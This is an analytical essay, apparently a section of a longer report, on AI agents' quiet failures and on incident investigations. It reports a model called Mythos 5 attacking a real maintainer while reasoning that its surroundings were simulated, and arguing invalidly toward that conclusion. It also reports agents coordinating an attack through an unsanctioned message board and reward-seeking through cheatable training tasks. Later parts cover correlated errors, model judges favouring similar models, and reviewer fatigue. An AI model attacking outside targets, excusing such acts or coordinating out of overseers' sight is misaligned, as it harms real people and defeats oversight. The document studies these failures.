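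Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst run in a simulator. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model was continuing from, adding up to 16 pieces of information that showed or suggested that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16, it kept attacking in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

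This looks worse than Anthropic's result, where one explicit line stopped the original upload every time. Placement may explain some of the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest output, while the edits were in a summary that also contained contrary claims.

Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument that the models gave about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. All of the invalid arguments they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas honest confusion should produce some mistakes in the other direction.

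The UK case therefore weakens the July reading further. Telling a model that it has no internet access may encourage it to conclude that real people are simulated, but a model can reach that conclusion without a misconfigured test.

In 100 new simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 per cent of samples, compared with 1 per cent for Opus 5 and 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

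METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents had coordinated their attack on Hugging Face over several days through an unsanctioned message board. Anthropic reported no such coordination in its four incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* links breaches at three AI companies to a single test supplier. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents but does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026, so the detailed evidence about them still comes mainly from Anthropic, which trained the models.

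### Where the bias came from

Anthropic searched its training data for the cause of the biased reasoning and found no single one. Many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may have learned to assume that they are in one whenever they are unsure. If so, this would have helped them keep believing what they had been told, that the network was a simulation. In about 0.025 per cent of training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that its surroundings were simulated. But this became less common as training went on, so the rewards don't seem to have encouraged it consistently.

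Anthropic probably made the problem worse when it chose which version of Mythos 5 to release. It trained one version with exercises that reward a model for stopping when a task is legitimately blocked, and another without them. It released the second, which employees found much more usable. There was also weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

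That was pressure to make a more attractive product, not to save resources. The exercises already existed, and Anthropic doesn't say it dropped them to save computation. Simulated training environments are presumably cheaper than real ones, but a developer would have good reason to keep a partly trained model away from real websites even if simulation saved no money.

The closest thing to efficiency pressure in Anthropic's account is haste in building training environments. By spring 2026, the company was producing them faster than it could check them, and in April it flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for faults such as tasks that a model could cheat on. Anthropic suspects that such faults contributed to the incidents, and the link to reward-seeking makes this plausible. But the company hasn't shown that more time for checking would have prevented the incidents.

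Some of the fixes take almost no effort. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that a task can be solved, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a misconfigured network leaves the model online, the statement that it has no access is false, but the instruction not to access the internet still applies.

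## How quiet failures could add up to a catastrophe

A driver who reaches a closed bridge loses 40 minutes. For quiet failures like this to add up to a catastrophe, four further conditions have to hold:

1. Many systems share the false assumption.
2. Nobody detects the failure for a long time.
3. The systems act without anyone reviewing their decisions.
4. The harm is hard to reverse.

Suppose a group of systems makes a million decisions a day, and 0.1 per cent of them fall outside the assumed conditions. Suppose also that half of those 1,000 decisions are wrong because the assumption fails. That adds 500 errors a day, which lowers average accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. If the problem goes undetected for 60 days, it causes 30,000 extra errors.

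A random check would probably miss this. If the operator samples 1,000 decisions a day and normally finds 98 per cent of them correct, chance alone typically moves that figure by about 0.4 points. The operator would have to check more than 300,000 decisions to shrink that chance error to half the size of the drop. Ten checks would probably be enough if the operator looked only at decisions outside the assumed conditions, because about five would be wrong. But the operator can't pick those out without first thinking of the assumption.

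Faster detection, better review and easier repair all reduce the total. If detection takes one day, there are 500 errors instead of 30,000. Reviewers who catch 90 per cent of the 30,000 errors leave 3,000.

Sharing an assumption instead affects when failures happen. Suppose ten firms each run systems of this size, and each firm's assumption fails in one year out of ten. If the assumptions are independent, an average of one firm fails each year, and the chance that all ten fail in the same year is one in 10 billion. If the firms share one assumption, all ten fail together once a decade on average. The expected number of errors is the same in both cases, but ten failures at once are much harder to cope with.

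### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

Competition can push firms towards the same system even when they would do better with different ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same pool. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. They prove that, under two fairly natural conditions and for some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet the two would hire better people overall if both used humans.

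The proof considers an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or a human evaluator. Suppose both firms use the algorithm. One can switch to its human evaluator without loss. If the other also switches, it becomes a weaker competitor and leaves better candidates for the first, so the total quality of the people hired goes up. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate, each firm has a reason to prefer it, but total quality is still lower than if both used human evaluators.

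This loss can occur without a false assumption or a sudden change, and it may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

Buying models from different suppliers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

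Part of this agreement may arise because some questions are hard for all the models. Suppose two models each answer 95 per cent of easy questions correctly but only 25 per cent of hard ones, and their mistakes are independent among questions of the same difficulty. If half the questions are hard, each model is wrong 40 per cent of the time. Multiplying the two error rates would give 16 per cent as the share of questions both get wrong, but the true figure is 28 per cent because both make most of their mistakes on the hard questions.

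Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that accounting for the difficulty of each question greatly reduced the measured correlation between models and sometimes reversed it. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that falls in a blind spot shared by all the models looks like a hard question. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation seemed to disappear, and it returned as they added models from other companies. They could not determine whether difficulty or a shared blind spot was the right explanation.

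If someone relies on ten models and all of them fail at once, the damage is the same whether the models share a blind spot or the questions are hard for every model. Using a more varied set of models would help if the cause is a shared blind spot, but much less if the questions are hard.

Newer evidence suggests that some variety helps. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how alike 38 models were by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts, since texts with shared patterns take less room when compressed together. They then looked for shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors beyond chance fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar, which is still above chance. They did not test agents, or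 whether choosing dissimilar models makes a combined system more reliable.

Copies of one model add very little. If the errors of $N$ forecasters have an average correlation of $\rho$, together they are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between agents running on the same model, so ten of them are worth roughly 1.4. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than one agent alone at 70.2 per cent. Different companies' models can be just as closely correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, though some of the answers had probably leaked into their training data.

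All of these studies measure shared mistakes on questions, which does not establish that models also share assumptions about their environment. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found only limited evidence of correlated failures among deployed agents.

### Checks that fail along with the system

Shared mistakes can also delay detection. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that layers of safeguards protect a system only to the extent that they fail independently. Three checks that each miss 10 per cent of errors together miss 0.1 per cent if they fail independently, but 10 per cent if they all miss the same errors.

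Developers increasingly use language models to check other language models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that model judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51 per cent to 41. The paper also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, though the difficulty of the questions may explain part of that trend.

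Slow detection has certainly happened in practice: it took years for the Epic sepsis model and months for the earliest of Anthropic's security-test incidents.

### Reviewers who stop checking

In early 2026, most agents still seemed to have some human supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of nearly a million sampled actions appeared to have a human in the loop, though Claude made these classifications and Anthropic had a limited view of its customers' systems. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for highly complex ones, so people seemed to supervise less where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

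People also approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, which seems plausible, but users generally interrupt when they notice something wrong, and quiet failures are hard to notice.

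A human reviewer may also catch very few errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents erodes the skills that supervision requires. Users who face repeated approval requests stop reading them closely. Experienced programmers trust an agent's plan to describe what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Over time, people who rarely do the work themselves get worse at noticing problems. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that operators become less prepared to take over as machines do more of the work.

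Suppose people review 73 per cent of the decisions in the worked example. If they catch 90 per cent of the errors in those decisions, about 10,000 of the 30,000 errors get through. If tired reviewers catch only 20 per cent, nearly 26,000 get through, although the operator can still truthfully report that people review 73 per cent of decisions.

Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports and on studies of other kinds of automation. Researchers have observed agents acting without review and have some direct evidence of approval fatigue, but nobody has shown how much skill the supervisors of AI agents lose over several years. Developers can also prevent some of the damage. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding pauses for thought, rotating reviewers and making sure that staff keep practising the underlying work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) likewise treats an agent's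 autonomy as a design choice separate from its capability. But all of these measures take staff time, so a company under pressure to save money has a reason to skip them.

### When the damage lasts

Most of what agents do today can be undone. Anthropic classified 0.8 per cent of the sampled actions as irreversible, such as emailing a customer. If the same share of errors were irreversible, 240 of the 30,000 errors would be permanent, and many of those would be trivial.

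That percentage could be misleading after 60 days, because people and other systems will have acted on the wrong decisions. A hospital can correct a false entry in a patient's record in a minute, but it can't undo two months of treatment based on it. Organisations may also come to depend on a system too heavily to switch it off for repairs.

How much harm quiet failures do depends largely on where people use these systems. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems have generally become more reliable since January 2025 but still commonly make mistakes on complex tasks. No combination of methods yet ensures the reliability that critical domains require. People also have fewer chances to step in before an agent's mistake does harm, and when agents work in groups, one agent's error can spread to the others. Bengio and colleagues expect competition to pressure companies to spend less on safeguards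 such as limited permissions.

Each of the four conditions has some real-world support, but a catastrophe would require all of them at once in critical systems, and that combination is still conjecture. The Epic model came fairly close, since hundreds of hospitals used it, its weakness took years to emerge and a missed case of sepsis can kill. But it only advised doctors, who could still recognise sepsis themselves. A similar failure in software that controlled a country's power grid or payments without review could do far more damage.

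### Whether narrow systems are safer

Some researchers see specialisation as a way to make AI safer. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that developers can get very broad capabilities from a collection of services that each perform a bounded task, including developing new services, so nobody needs to build a single general agent with goals of its own. In his view, optimising a system strongly for one task constrains what it does, so efficiency pressure can help keep it focused and safe. Services from competing developers can also check one another.

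Drexler's services have narrow tasks, which is different from having narrow assumptions. He uses translation as an example of a bounded task that benefits from broad knowledge of the world, and a translator with that knowledge may well be less brittle than one without it. A collection of services still depends on every service having correct assumptions about what the others will send it. The unit that failed on Ariane 5 had a very limited job, and it failed because it received a number its designers had ruled out. Competing services are also weaker checks on one another if they share mistakes.

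Drexler's proposal would probably limit how much damage one service could do, but it wouldn't ensure that people noticed when a service failed. He has a chapter on the remaining risks, including misuse and the possibility that such services make dangerous agents easier to build.

Incompetence also seems easier to contain than the competent pursuit of a wrong goal. A route planner that sends drivers to a closed bridge doesn't hide its mistakes or resist correction, and once somebody notices, switching it off ends the problem. A capable agent with a wrong goal might conceal what it was doing and work around each repair. This suggests that narrow assumptions are more likely to cause a very damaging accident than a permanent loss of human control.

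Brittleness can also limit the damage it causes by discouraging customers from using AI. Beren Millidge told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that if AI has not transformed the world by 2036, the most likely technical reason is a lasting gap between training environments and reality. He thinks such a gap is unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises in practice. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, added that models' weak spots and difficulty checking their own work currently limit what people can do with them. But people work around the weaknesses they have noticed, so these limits on use protect them much less against quiet failures.

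Making systems more general could remove some of their narrow assumptions, but it could also spread a bad strategy to more tasks. If varied training favours reward-seeking, as Meinke's toy model suggests, a system could seek reward in every task it performs.

Some systems are broadly capable but still depend on one narrow assumption. They also don't fit the choice between an incompetent system and a competent one with a wrong goal. KataGo, which had a blind spot for rings of stones, was one such system. Mythos 5 was another, although its assumption that the internet was simulated only partly explains its attacks. In a system like Mythos 5, a false assumption and a harmful strategy can reinforce each other, and the system's competence makes the result more dangerous.
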